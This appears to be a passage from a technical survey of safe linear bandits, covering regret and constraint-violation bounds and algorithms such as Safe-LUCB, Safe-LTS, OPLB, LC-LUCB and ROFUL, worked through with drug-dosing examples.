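If the set of permitted actions is a ball, every point on its surface is an extreme point, and there is no second-best one. On a disc, an action at a small angle φ from the best action loses a fraction of about φ²/2 of the optimal benefit, which is 0.5% at 0.1 radians and 0.005% at 0.01 radians. Even a small error in the estimate of θ therefore moves the chosen action slightly and loses some benefit.

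Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis use this to derive a lower bound for every method. They take θ to have length about 1 and consider a direction perpendicular to the agent's final estimate of it.

- Let q be the sum of the squared components of the agent's actions in that direction. This exploration costs about q/2 in regret.
- The squared error of the final estimate in that direction is on average at least 1/(d + q). An agent that had this estimate from the start would still lose about half the squared error per round, or roughly T/(2q) in total when q is large compared with d.

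They show that regret is at least the sum of these two terms over all d − 1 perpendicular directions. The sum q/2 + T/(2q) is smallest at q = √T, where it equals √T, so total regret is of order d√T. On a polytope with a gap, the second term disappears once the error is small enough.

Their proof draws θ from a normal distribution that doesn't depend on T, so the result applies to average problems as well as worst-case ones. For a finite set of actions, they show that average regret over random θ grows only like log² T if very small gaps are not too likely. Comparing average regret seems to me the fairest way to compare the two shapes, although the constants are far from informative. For two dimensions and a million rounds, the lower bound on the sphere guarantees only that average regret is at least 12.

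On a ball, the dimension factor in the regret depends on the details of the model, but the √T rate is more robust. *Linear Bandits on Uniformly Convex Sets* (Kerdreux, Roux and colleagues, 2021) lists methods with regret of order √(dT), up to logarithms, for balls and extends them to some other strongly curved sets. *A Perturbation Approach to Unconstrained Linear Bandits* (2026) proves a lower bound of the same order on the unit ball, up to a logarithmic factor, under slightly nonstandard feedback assumptions. For sets with weaker curvature, Kerdreux and colleagues get a milder dependence on dimension, but their rates in T range from √T to nearly T.

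Curved sets have one advantage over polytopes. On a ball, a small error in θ moves the best action only a little, but on a polytope the best action stays the same until θ crosses a boundary and then jumps to another corner. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis therefore warned that separating tests from exploitation might not work for general sets. Hanawal and colleagues' later method shows that this problem eventually disappears for a fixed polytope with a gap. It returns if the gap is tiny compared with 1/√T, since the agent then can't tell the two best corners apart in the time available.

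### Exploration and slack

An agent that plays only corners can still be exploring. The unlucky clinic above chose (1, 1/2) mainly because it knew so little about the second drug. But OFUL's exploration is restricted, because it skips a dose with a low index even if one more reading there would settle which of two better doses is best. *Experimental Design for Regret Minimization in Linear Bandits* (2020) notes that optimistic algorithms are suboptimal in many problems, and proposes an algorithm that chooses actions partly for the information they provide.

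A more serious concern for safety is that a corner has no slack in the limits that define it. Some of these may be harmless, such as the rule that doses can't be negative. But if no side-effect limit were active at x*, x* would still be optimal without them. So whenever the side-effect limits affect the best dose, that dose sits exactly on at least one of them.

Errors about θ and errors about A therefore have very different consequences. In the example, the clinic can misjudge the second drug's benefit by a factor of ten and lose nothing. But if it knows the benefits and thinks a unit of the second drug adds 0.9 to the side effect, when the true figure is 1, it places the corner at (1, 0.556), and every patient's side effect exceeds the limit by 0.056. If it thinks the figure is 1.1, it places the corner at (1, 0.455), and every patient loses 0.09 units of benefit. Halving either error roughly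 halves the harm, but even a tiny error does some harm.

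## Why do unknown constraints rule out small regret and small violations together?

Any error in the estimate of the side-effect matrix A does some harm. More data shrink the error, but Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee that the harm fades fast enough to keep both E_T and S_T near log² T, the rate that a known polytope allows. For every algorithm there is a problem on which the larger of the expected E_T and the expected S_T is at least of order √T, even though all the wrong corners of that problem are clearly wrong.

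The precise definition of "clearly wrong" covers the corners of the known region as well as those of S, because a clinic that doesn't know S has to rule out both. A problem is Δ-well-separated if each of these corners, apart from x*, either gives at least Δ less benefit than x* or exceeds a limit by at least Δ. The two-drug example is 1/2-well-separated (before scaling), since its second-best safe corner gives 1/2 less benefit and the unsafe corner (1, 1) exceeds the side-effect limit by 1/2. If the clinic knew where the corners were, it could choose only among them, and the gap argument would bound both sums by order log² T/Δ. The hard problems in the theorem are 1/8-well-separated.

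### One drug with two possible strengths

The proof needs only one drug. The dose x lies between 0 and 1, the benefit is x, and the side effect ax must not exceed 1/4. The clinic doesn't know a, which takes one of two values for some κ between 0 and 1/4:

- if the drug is mild, a = (1 − κ)/2 and the best dose is 1/(2(1 − κ));
- if the drug is harsh, a = (1 + κ)/2 and the best dose is 1/(2(1 + κ)).

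With κ = 0.01, the best doses are about 0.505 and 0.495. The noise in every reading follows a bell curve with variance 1.

The corners are 0, 1 and the best dose. A dose of 0 loses the whole benefit of the best dose, which is at least 1/(2 × 1.25) = 0.4. A dose of 1 exceeds the limit by a − 1/4, which is (1 − 2κ)/4 for the mild drug and (1 + 2κ)/4 for the harsh one. The smallest of these gaps is 1/8, for the mild drug at κ = 1/4, so both cases are 1/8-well-separated.

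The same difficulty occurs inside larger problems. Even if the clinic in the two-drug example already knows that the best mixture contains a full dose of the first drug, it still has to find where the side-effect limit cuts the edge from (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is a one-dimensional problem of this kind. Gangrade and colleagues argue that one can embed the pair in essentially any class of problems this way.

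### The proof

The point halfway between the two best doses is m = 1/(2(1 − κ²)). If the drug is mild, a patient who gets less than m loses at least

1/(2(1 − κ)) − m = κ/(2(1 − κ²)) ≥ κ/2.

If the drug is harsh, a patient who gets m or more exceeds the limit by at least

((1 + κ)/2) m − 1/4 = κ/(4(1 − κ)) ≥ κ/4.

Every dose is therefore bad in one of the two cases. (The proof sketch in the paper puts the midpoint at 2/(1 − κ²), which is above the maximum dose, and both costs at 2κ. The full proof in its appendix has the values above.)

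So the clinic has to find out which drug it has. The benefit readings don't help, because they look the same in both cases. The average side-effect reading at dose x differs by κx between the cases. The mean of n readings at full dose is typically off by 1/√n, so the clinic needs about κ⁻² readings before the difference is as large as the typical error. At doses near 1/2, where the clinic wants to treat, it needs four times as many.

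T full-dose readings are at least as informative as any T readings the clinic can collect, however it chooses the doses, because the clinic could convert each full-dose reading into a reading at any dose x. Multiplying the full-dose reading by x and adding independent bell-curve noise with mean 0 and variance 1 − x² gives a result with mean ax and variance x² + (1 − x²) = 1, exactly like a real reading at dose x.

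Let κ = 1/√T, with T at least 16 so that κ is at most 1/4. The mean of T full-dose readings follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√T, and its centre also differs by 1/√T between the two cases. The best way to guess the case is to put a cut-off halfway between the centres, which is wrong about 31% of the time in either case. For any rule, the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.617.

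The clinic's treatment record gives such a rule if we read it as a guess of "mild" when at least half of the patients got m or more, and as a guess of "harsh" otherwise. Let p be the probability of guessing "mild" when the drug is harsh, and q the probability of guessing "harsh" when it is mild. Then p + q ≥ 0.617.

- A wrong guess of "mild" means that at least T/2 patients exceeded the limit by κ/4 or more. The expected S_T with the harsh drug is therefore at least pκT/8 = p√T/8.
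- A wrong guess of "harsh" means that more than T/2 patients lost κ/2 or more. The expected E_T with the mild drug is therefore at least qκT/4 = q√T/4.

Combining the two gives

8 × (expected S_T, harsh drug) + 4 × (expected E_T, mild drug) ≥ 0.617√T.

At least one of the two expectations is therefore at least 0.617√T/12, which is above √T/20. Gangrade and colleagues bound p + q with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, a general tool that gives about 0.30 in place of 0.617, and their final bound is √T/64.

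Both constants are small. After a million patients, √T/20 is 50, while log² T is about 191, so the theorem matters for how the sums grow but barely constrains their size in a short trial. The bad problem also depends on the algorithm and on T. Gangrade and Saligrama summarise the bound as holding "no matter the instance", which is too strong, because a clinic that always gives the best dose for the harsh drug has E_T = S_T = 0 if the drug is harsh.

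### Precision and near-ties

Lower bounds of order √T were known long before this theorem, but they usually rely on near-ties. Suppose two treatments differ in benefit by 1/√T. It takes about T patients to tell them apart, and each wrong choice adds 1/√T to the regret, so the total regret is about √T. *On the Complexity of Bandit Linear Optimization* (Shamir, 2014) uses a construction of this type for actions in a cylinder. All but one of the hidden loss vector's entries are +μ or −μ with random signs, where μ is of order √(d/T). The learner has to discover the signs, but each one makes very little difference to the loss. The resulting lower bound is of order d√T.

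In such constructions the gap shrinks as T grows, but in the one-drug problem the gaps between corners don't shrink. As κ falls, the loss at dose 0 approaches 1/2 and the excess at dose 1 approaches 1/4. The clinic quickly learns that both doses are wrong, but it still has difficulty locating the right corner precisely. After t rounds, no method can locate good and safe actions more precisely than about 1/√t, a limit that Gangrade and colleagues call a precision barrier.

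One can picture each corner of the unknown polytope as smeared into a small region of width about 1/√t. The clinic aims at a point in this region and typically misses the true corner by about 1/√t, and these misses add up to

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T ≈ 2√T.

The gap argument for known polytopes also fails here. It multiplies each loss by ρ_t(x_t)/Δ, which is valid only if every loss is at least Δ. When the corner's location is uncertain, losses can be arbitrarily small, so the bound is again the sum of the noise scales, which is of order √T.

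The difference from near-ties is clearest when regret is averaged over problems. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis report earlier results by Mersereau and colleagues for known actions whose rewards depend on one unknown number. In that setting, worst-case regret is of order √T, but average regret is only of order log T. Roughly, only problems with a gap below 1/√t are confusing in round t. They make up about a 1/√t share of all problems, and the regret on each is about 1/√t in that round. The average regret in round t is therefore about 1/t, which sums to about log T over T rounds.

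The one-drug problem remains hard even when we average over values of a. Suppose a is drawn at random between 3/8 and 5/8. For almost every value of a, the clinic in round t can't yet rule out other values about 1/√t away. The average loss in round t is still of order 1/√t, so the total is still of order √T.

The unit ball also has average regret of order √T, but there exploration itself adds regret. In the one-drug problem, √T remains even if full-dose readings carry no penalty, because the penalty for an error is proportional to the error and not to its square.

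The precision barrier also affects a clinic that only has to recommend a treatment at the end of a trial. Das, Azize and Basu show in *Safely Optimal* that identifying the best safe policy exactly is statistically unstable when the constraints are unknown. They therefore aim for a safe policy whose reward is within ε of the best. Chen and colleagues also observe that methods that identify good actions quickly guarantee safety only up to a given precision.

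### Choosing which sum to keep small

Under the theorem, an algorithm can still keep one of the two sums small, and this is trivial if the other sum doesn't matter. A clinic that always gives a dose of 0 has S_T = 0 and E_T of about T/2, and one that always gives a dose of 1 has E_T = 0 and S_T of about T/4. The useful question is whether one sum can be tiny while the other is still only of order √T.

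A simplified calculation suggests that it can. Suppose a = 1/2, so the best dose is 1/2, and suppose the clinic's estimate of the best dose in round t has a bell-curve error with standard deviation 2/√t, about what t readings near the best dose would give. The clinic gives its estimate minus z standard deviations, so a positive z means caution and a negative z means boldness. After a million patients, the expected sums are roughly as follows.

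| z | E_T | S_T |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 34 | 4,000 |
| −1 | 330 | 2,200 |
| 0 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 1 | 4,300 | 170 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 17 |

Raising z from 0 to 2 cuts the violations by a factor of nearly 50 but raises the regret only by a factor of 5, because large errors are rare under a bell curve. To avoid violations in all rounds with high probability, z has to grow with T, though only slowly, like the confidence radius. This adds a logarithmic factor to the regret.

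The calculation assumes the readings are available, but a hard method has to collect them safely, starting from its known safe action. Hard methods still achieve S_T = 0 with high probability and E_T of order √T, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on d and the safety margin M. The inequality from the proof shows that they can't improve on the order √T. If the chance of any violation is at most 1%, then p is at most 0.01, and the expected E_T with the mild drug is at least 0.15√T. Knowing a safe action doesn't remove this lower bound, because the clinic in the one-drug problem already knows from the start that a dose of 0 is safe with a margin of 1/4.

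DOSS (Doubly-Optimistic Safe Selection), the method of Gangrade and colleagues, is at the other end of the trade-off and is optimistic about both reward and safety. It needs no known safe action and, under a mild condition on the constraints at the optimum, keeps E_T to order log² T and S_T to order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The same inequality implies that if E_T grows only like log² T for the mild drug, the expected S_T for the harsh drug must eventually be at least about 0.07√T.

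Whether a clinic should prefer the bold end depends on how bad a slight overdose is. In S_T, harm is proportional to the excess, but Gangrade and colleagues also consider penalties equal to the excess raised to a power h. The same pair of drugs shows that either E_T is at least of order √T or the total penalty is at least of order T^(1 − h/2). For h = 1/2, which makes small excesses count for more, the lower bound on the penalty grows like T^(3/4). For h = 2, it doesn't grow with T, and DOSS keeps the total squared excess to order log² T. If harm rises with the square of the excess, a clinic can therefore have both low regret and low total harm, even though it can't locate the corner any more precisely.

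## How can an agent explore without ever breaking the constraint?

Almost all methods with hard enforcement work the same way. The clinic starts from a treatment it knows is safe, whose side effect is some margin M below the limit. In each round, it gives whichever dose in the pessimistic set has the highest optimistic index for benefit. As the readings shrink the confidence set for the side effect, the pessimistic set grows and better doses become available.

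On the confidence event, every dose in the pessimistic set is safe, so S_T = 0. Bounding the regret is harder, because the pessimistic set has to grow toward the optimal dose.

### How the safe set grows

In the earlier single-drug example, the side effect is 0.5 per unit and the limit is 0.25, so the largest safe dose is 0.5. Suppose the benefit equals the dose, and the clinic initially knows only that the side effect per unit is at most 1, so doses up to 0.25 are safe from the start. The clinic always gives the largest dose it can certify as safe. If the confidence radius is 2 and the estimates happen to be exact, that dose rises as follows.

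| Largest certified dose | Patients treated so far |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 to 240 |
| 0.30 | about 500 |
| 0.40 | about 2,100 |
| 0.45 | about 7,700 |
| 0.49 | about 167,000 |

For the first 240 patients, the dose stays at 0.25 because the data can't yet show that a higher dose is safe than the prior bound already allows. Much later, the gap between the dose and 0.5 shrinks roughly like 4/√n after n patients. By patient 167,000, the clinic has lost about 3,400 units of benefit, whereas it would have lost about 42,000 by staying at 0.25.

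### Why plain optimism gets stuck

A clinic with a single drug raises the dose to get more benefit, and the higher doses provide the data it needs. If it has several drugs, though, it can settle on one that looks good and stop learning about the others.

The regret proof for a known feasible set relies on x* being one of the agent's options, so that the highest index is at least the optimal benefit. Here x* is usually not an option, because the pessimistic test replaces the true side effect with an upper bound. If the true side effect of x* equals the limit, that upper bound is almost always above the limit, so x* stays outside the pessimistic set however long the clinic runs.

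To see the damage, suppose each patient can take an old drug or a new one, but not both.

- The old drug has a benefit of 0.3 per unit. The clinic knows that it doesn't cause the side effect and that doses up to 1 are allowed.
- The new drug has a benefit of 0.9 per unit and a side effect of 0.2 per unit, neither of which the clinic knows. The limit is 0.1, so the best dose is 0.5, with a benefit of 0.45.

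Let w be the half-width of the clinic's uncertainty about each of the new drug's two coefficients. As before, assume that the estimates are exact and that the clinic knows the side effect is at most 1 per unit. The table gives the optimistic index of the new drug at its largest certified dose. (The last column multiplies the bonus by 10, for reasons explained below.)

| w | Largest certified dose | Plain index | Index with 10 times the bonus |
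|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 4.09 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 2.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The old drug's index settles near 0.3. With a confidence radius of 4, the plain clinic gives about 260 patients the new drug at a dose of 0.1. By then w is about 2.1 and the new drug's index has fallen below 0.3. The index would rise above 0.3 again if w fell below 0.15, but the clinic has stopped collecting the data needed to shrink w. Almost every later patient gets the old drug and loses 0.15, so regret grows in proportion to T.

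Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) also saw this failure in simulations in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*. On random problems, the plain rule generally had poor regret because it didn't explore enough to enlarge the safe set.

### Exploring on purpose

One remedy is to explore before optimising. In Safe-LUCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, the agent spends the first T′ rounds on random actions from a small region that is safe under every parameter vector of the permitted size. These actions cover all directions, so the uncertainty about any action, including x*, shrinks at a rate of 1/√T′. The agent then applies the optimistic rule within the pessimistic set.

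The right length for the first phase depends on the slack at the optimum, which is the distance between the limit and the side effect of x*. If the slack is positive and the agent knows its size, a first phase of order log T is enough to bring x* into the pessimistic set and keep it there. The usual proof applies from then on, and the regret is of order √T log T.

If the slack is zero or unknown, the agent can't be sure that x* will ever enter the set. It may lose about 1/√T′ in every later round, or T/√T′ in total. Exploration adds a loss of order T′. The two terms balance at T′ = T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3) log T. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

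The slack is zero whenever the unknown limit affects the best action, so the √T guarantee covers only problems in which it doesn't. In those problems, the limit still affects which actions are safe to try, and the first phase can be long. With two drugs, noise of width 1, a limit of 1/2 and slack of 0.1, the formula for T′ gives roughly 320,000 rounds of random exploration in a run of a million. (This assumes the simplest case of the model, where the benefit and the side effect have the same coefficients.) Amani and colleagues also propose a variant that estimates the slack during exploration and stops early. It did well in a simulation with positive slack, but they don't prove a better rate for it.

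Khezeli and Bitar spread the exploration over the whole run. Their safety limit applies to the benefit itself. A known baseline treatment has an expected benefit of at least b0, and no patient's expected benefit may fall below a lower level b. They call the difference b0 − b an exploration budget. Early on, their algorithm, SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation), mixes the baseline with a random component small enough that it can't lower the expected benefit by more than this budget.

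For example, suppose the baseline has a benefit of 0.5, the floor is 0.45, and an untested treatment could have a benefit as low as −1. Then the untested treatment can make up at most 1/30 of the mixture. The information in a reading grows with the square of the dose, so it takes 900 patients on this mixture to learn as much about the untested treatment as from one patient who takes it at full strength. If the gap between the baseline and the floor were ten times smaller, it would take about a hundred times as many patients.

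SEGE tracks how much the data reveal about the least-explored direction. It explores when this amount falls behind a schedule, and otherwise gives the treatment that looks best, provided that treatment passes the safety test. Khezeli and Bitar prove expected regret of order √T log T. Their problem is easier than the clinic's, where a side-effect limit cuts through a polytope, because it has two features that the clinic's lacks. First, the best treatment is at least as good as the baseline, so it has slack of at least b0 − b. Second, the set of permitted actions is an ellipsoid, on which a small error in the estimated benefits causes a loss of only about the error squared. If the information in every direction grows like √t, the squared error in round t is about 1/√t, and these losses add up to order √T.

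### Widening the bonus

The agent can also avoid separate exploration by being more optimistic about rewards, and this works even when the limit is tight at x*. The proof is short when the safe action is 0 and there is a single unknown limit ⟨a, x⟩ ≤ α, so M = α. As before, r_t is the confidence radius and ℓ_t(x) is the length of x with weights V_{t−1}⁻¹.

Although x* fails the pessimistic test, a smaller dose of the same mixture passes it. On the confidence event, the estimated side effect of x* is at most r_t ℓ_t(x*) above the true one, so

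⟨â_{t−1}, x*⟩ + r_t ℓ_t(x*) ≤ ⟨a, x*⟩ + 2 r_t ℓ_t(x*) ≤ α + 2 r_t ℓ_t(x*).

The left-hand side is proportional to the dose. If we multiply x* by

γ = α / (α + 2 r_t ℓ_t(x*)),

the left-hand side is at most α, and γx* is in the pessimistic set. (The set of permitted actions must contain the whole segment from 0 to x*, which is true of any convex set that contains 0.)

Now multiply the reward bonus by some k ≥ 1. The estimated benefit of x* is at most r_t ℓ_t(x*) below the true benefit, so the index of γx* is at least

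γ (⟨θ, x*⟩ + (k − 1) r_t ℓ_t(x*)).

This must be at least ⟨θ, x*⟩. Dividing by γ turns the requirement into

⟨θ, x*⟩ + (k − 1) r_t ℓ_t(x*) ≥ ⟨θ, x*⟩ + (2⟨θ, x*⟩/α) r_t ℓ_t(x*).

The uncertainty r_t ℓ_t(x*) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

k = 1 + 2⟨θ, x*⟩/α.

Shrinking x* reduces its benefit in proportion to the uncertainty about x*, and the wider bonus raises the index in the same proportion. These effects cancel, so the agent doesn't need the minimum amount of data in every direction that the first phase of Safe-LUCB provides.

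In the two-drug example, k = 1 + 2 × 0.45/0.1 = 10. With this value, the new drug's index never falls below 0.45 (last column of the table), so the clinic keeps returning to that drug until it has certified a dose close to 0.5.

The rest of the proof is standard. The dose x_t has the highest index in the pessimistic set, so its index is at least the optimal benefit, and its true benefit is at most (k + 1) r_t ℓ_t(x_t) below its index. Since the noise scale ρ_t(x_t) is 2 r_t ℓ_t(x_t), patient t loses at most

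((k + 1)/2) ρ_t(x_t) = (1 + ⟨θ, x*⟩/α) ρ_t(x_t).

The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the noise scales by order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. The regret bound is therefore 1 + ⟨θ, x*⟩/α times the bound for a known feasible set without a gap.

An agent that doesn't know ⟨θ, x*⟩ can use an upper bound instead. Hutchinson and colleagues state the rule with the largest possible value of ⟨θ, x*⟩, which makes k equal to 1 + 2/α when θ and all actions have length at most 1. Using this bound can make the agent explore far more than necessary. Their own algorithm avoids a fixed multiplier by choosing each action's direction and length separately.

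Moradipari and colleagues had tried the same widening in simulations of one problem over 10,000 rounds and concluded that it can fail to achieve √T regret. The proof above contradicts that conclusion. Their simulations more likely show that the constant multiplying √T can be large, since a short run is weak evidence about a growth rate.

### Thompson sampling

Safe-LTS, the algorithm that Moradipari and colleagues propose, replaces the bonus with Thompson sampling, which William Thompson introduced in 1933. Thompson sampling draws a random benefit vector from those that are plausible given the data, then plays the action that would be best if that vector were the true one. A clinic that knows little about the new drug will sometimes draw a high benefit for it and try it. As readings accumulate, the draws concentrate around the true value, and misguided trials become rare.

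In Safe-LTS, the draw in round t is

θ̃ = θ̂_{t−1} + r_t V_{t−1}^(−1/2) η,

where η is a random vector. The matrix V_{t−1}^(−1/2) stretches η in the directions with the least data, so the draws vary most there. The agent then plays the best action for θ̃ in the pessimistic set. It randomises only the benefit vector and handles the side effect with an ordinary confidence set, so bad luck in the draw can't cause a violation.

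The proof requires η to be small enough to keep θ̃ near the estimate, and large enough that θ̃ is often optimistic, meaning the chosen action looks at least as good as x* really is. Without a safety limit, it is enough that η exceeds 1 in any fixed direction with some fixed probability p. With the limit, Moradipari and colleagues shrink x* as above and find that η must exceed 1 + 2/α, the same multiplier as before, with probability p. If η follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 + 2/α in each direction, p is about 16%.

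So most draws may fail to be optimistic. Accounting for those rounds multiplies the regret bound by about 4/p, or 25 here. Regret also grows faster with dimension. It is of order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with d√T for the widened bonus, because a random vector with d independent entries is about √d times as long as one of its entries. But each round's problem is easier to solve, because the agent maximises an ordinary linear function over a convex set.

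In simulations with four-dimensional actions and 10,000 rounds, the average regret of Safe-LTS was of the same order as that of ordinary Thompson sampling with full knowledge of the safe set. A version that steadily reduced the width of the draws did better. This makes sense, because the extra width only has to compensate for the difference between the pessimistic set and S, which shrinks over time. Moradipari and colleagues don't have a proof for this version.

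### Safety on average over a coin flip

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) weakens the requirement. In each round, the agent chooses a probability distribution over actions and draws its action from it, and only the distribution's expected side effect has to stay within the limit. The paper's algorithm, OPLB (Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit), picks the distribution with the highest widened index among those that pass the pessimistic test. Its regret is of order d√T/M, up to logarithmic factors.

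This version also works for unrelated treatments. Suppose a clinic must choose one of K such treatments at a fixed dose. Giving the safe treatment teaches the clinic nothing about the others, and it can't try smaller doses first, so no method can explore while keeping every action safe with high probability. The clinic can instead choose at random, with probabilities that keep the expected side effect within the limit. If the safe treatment has a side effect of 0.2, the limit is 0.5, and no side effect can exceed 1, the clinic can give an untested treatment with probability 0.375, because 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.5. For this setting, Pacchiano and colleagues prove regret of order √(KT)/M, again up to logarithmic factors.

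The possible distributions over K treatments form a polytope, and the pessimistic test cuts it with one linear limit. The best distribution is again a corner, and every corner of the cut polytope mixes at most two treatments. With m limits, the best distribution mixes at most m + 1 treatments.

For individual patients, though, the guarantee is weak. If the untested treatment has a side effect of 1, each patient who gets it exceeds the limit by 0.5. Over 1,000 patients, S_T grows by about 188, although the expected side effect is exactly at the limit in every round. Averaging over the coin flip lets patients below the limit offset those above it, which the positive parts in S_T were meant to prevent. This guarantee seems acceptable for a company that limits how many customers its notifications annoy, but much less so for a toxic drug.

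The 2024 paper by Pacchiano and colleagues strengthens these results with an algorithm called LC-LUCB (Linear Constraint Linear UCB). It keeps every single action safe with high probability, provided the set of permitted actions contains the whole segment from the safe action to every other action. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper also improves the multiplier k from the earlier paper's 1 + 2/M to 1 + 2(1 − r0)/M, where r0 is the safe action's reward, so an agent with a good safe action can explore less.

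| Algorithm | What stays within the limit | How the agent explores | Regret, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | every action | random actions at the start | √T with known slack, otherwise T^(2/3) |
| SEGE | every action | small random additions to a baseline | √T |
| Safe-LTS | every action | widened random draws | d^(3/2)√T/M |
| OPLB | the average over a random choice | widened bonus | d√T/M |
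| LC-LUCB | every action | widened bonus | (1 + (1 − r0)/M) d√T |

In simulations by Pacchiano and colleagues, LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS. Earlier, Moradipari and colleagues found that a widened-bonus rule beat Safe-LTS on many problems but not all. Both sets of experiments use only a few synthetic problems, so the theoretical advantage of √d is probably the better reason to prefer the widened bonus, if the agent has enough computing power.

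### The price of safety

For a general safe action, Gangrade and Saligrama write the factor that multiplies the regret bound as

1 + (reward gap)/M,

where the reward gap is the difference in benefit between x* and the safe action. With several unknown limits, M is the smallest of the safe action's margins. In the earlier example with benefit x1 + 2x2 and the unknown limit x2 ≤ 1/2, the price depends on the safe action as follows.

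| Safe action | Reward gap | Margin M | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| (1, 0.45) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 3 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.65 | 0.05 | 14 |

A small margin doesn't necessarily mean a high price. The action (1, 0.45) has a tenth of the margin of (1, 0) but also a tenth of its reward gap, so the price is the same. In general, moving the safe action straight towards an optimum on the limit shrinks both by the same proportion. The price is high at (0.45, 0.45), which is close to the limit but not to the optimum. No safe action in this example has a price below 3, because each unit of unused side effect could have allowed up to two more units of benefit from the second drug.

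To set the multiplier, the agent needs to know the safe action's margin M, or at least a lower bound on it. Pacchiano and colleagues suggest repeating the safe action until the readings give a rough estimate of M, which takes on the order of log T/M² rounds. For M = 0.1, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 1%, their analysis gives between about 15,000 and 61,000 rounds, provided the safe action's reward is at most 0.9.

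### A lower bound that depends on the margin

Some dependence on M is unavoidable. In their 2024 paper, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a problem with regret of at least

the larger of d√T/(8e²) and (1 − r0)/(21M²).

The first term applies to linear bandits without safety limits. The second comes from two problems in which the agent chooses mixtures of several treatments. In both, the safe treatment has a side effect M below the limit, and one candidate treatment is better than the safe one. In the favourable problem, the candidate's side effect is also M below the limit, and the agent should always use it. In the unfavourable problem, the candidate's side effect is 2M above the limit, and using it wastes some of the available margin because another treatment does more good with the same side effect.

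The agent can tell the cases apart only by using the candidate. The two possible side effects differ by 3M, so this takes a number of readings of order 1/M². In the unfavourable case, each use of the candidate costs benefit in proportion to 1 − r0, which gives the second term. (The printed proof slightly understates how much a reading reveals, but it also undercounts the cost of each use, and the stated bound survives both corrections.)

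The second term matters when the margin is tiny. If M = 5/√T, it equals (1 − r0)T/525, so regret grows in proportion to T and the average regret per round does not shrink. For larger margins, the lower and upper bounds are far apart. With d = 2, r0 = 0.5, M = 0.01 and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 240, while the upper bound is 51 times a quantity of order d√T.

The lower bound also has a separate term rather than a factor multiplying √T. For a fixed margin, that term stays constant as T grows, so the theorem doesn't show that the factor 1 + (reward gap)/M is unavoidable in long runs. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether even 1/M² is the right dependence on M.

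### When the safe action has no margin

All of these guarantees require M to be positive. In the earlier case where the second drug relieves a side effect of the first, the limit is a1x1 − a2x2 ≤ 0. Giving no treatment then has M = 0, so the regret bounds become infinite.

Smaller doses don't help here. Halving a mixture halves both its estimated side effect and the uncertainty about it, so if their sum was above zero, it still is. A mixture that fails the pessimistic test therefore fails it at every size. The result depends on the ratio of the two drugs, and even a tiny dose with a bad ratio breaks the limit, though only slightly.

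With several limits, one such ratio makes M zero, no matter how much room the other limits leave. The clinic then needs a mixture that has a clear surplus of the second drug and has already been shown to be safe. If a standard treatment of this kind exists, the objection is much weaker, because even a small margin is acceptable when the treatment is nearly optimal. If none exists, someone has to try different ratios on patients before the algorithm starts, and S_T does not include any harm to them.

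## Can an agent choose a direction boldly and a step length cautiously?

The hard methods described so far choose a dose directly from the pessimistic set. If giving no treatment is safe with some margin, the clinic can also first choose the proportions of the drugs, which fix a direction from the origin, and then choose how far to go in that direction. In Hutchinson and colleagues' version, which they call directional optimism, the direction comes from the optimistic set and the length from the pessimistic set.

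Suppose the best safe action x* has a positive benefit. Benefit grows in proportion to dose, so a larger dose of the same mixture would be better if it were also safe. This means x* must be the longest safe action in its direction. For every mixture with a positive benefit, the best safe dose is likewise the largest safe dose. The clinic therefore has to learn which direction is best and where the safe part of that direction ends.

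### One round of ROFUL

The algorithm is called ROFUL, short for "restrained optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits". A round works as follows when there is one unknown limit, ⟨a, x⟩ ≤ α.

1. Update the estimates of θ and a and the matrix V from all earlier rounds.
2. Compute the optimistic and pessimistic sets.
3. Find the aim x̃_t, the action in the optimistic set with the highest index ⟨θ̂_{t−1}, x⟩ + r_t ℓ_t(x).
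4. Find the largest multiple of x̃_t, up to x̃_t itself, that is in the pessimistic set. Also find the largest multiple with length at most α, which is safe even without data. Let γ_t be the larger of the two multipliers.
5. Play x_t = γ_t x̃_t and record the readings.

In the two-drug example, the benefit is x1 + 2x2 and the unknown limit is x2 ≤ 1/2. Suppose both estimates are exact and both confidence sets are discs of radius 0.2, so that r_t ℓ_t(x) is 0.2 times the length of x. The action with the highest index is (1, 0.75). Its length is 1.25, so its side effect could plausibly be as low as 0.75 − 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.5, which is just acceptable.

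The side effect could also be as high as 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, twice the limit, so the pessimistic test allows the aim to be multiplied by at most 0.5. The bound on the length of a allows a multiplier of only 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The clinic uses the larger multiplier and gives (0.5, 0.375).

| Action | Doses | Benefit | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Aim | (1, 0.75) | 2.5 | 0.75 |
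| Longest safe dose towards the aim | (0.67, 0.5) | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| Dose given | (0.5, 0.375) | 1.25 | 0.375 |

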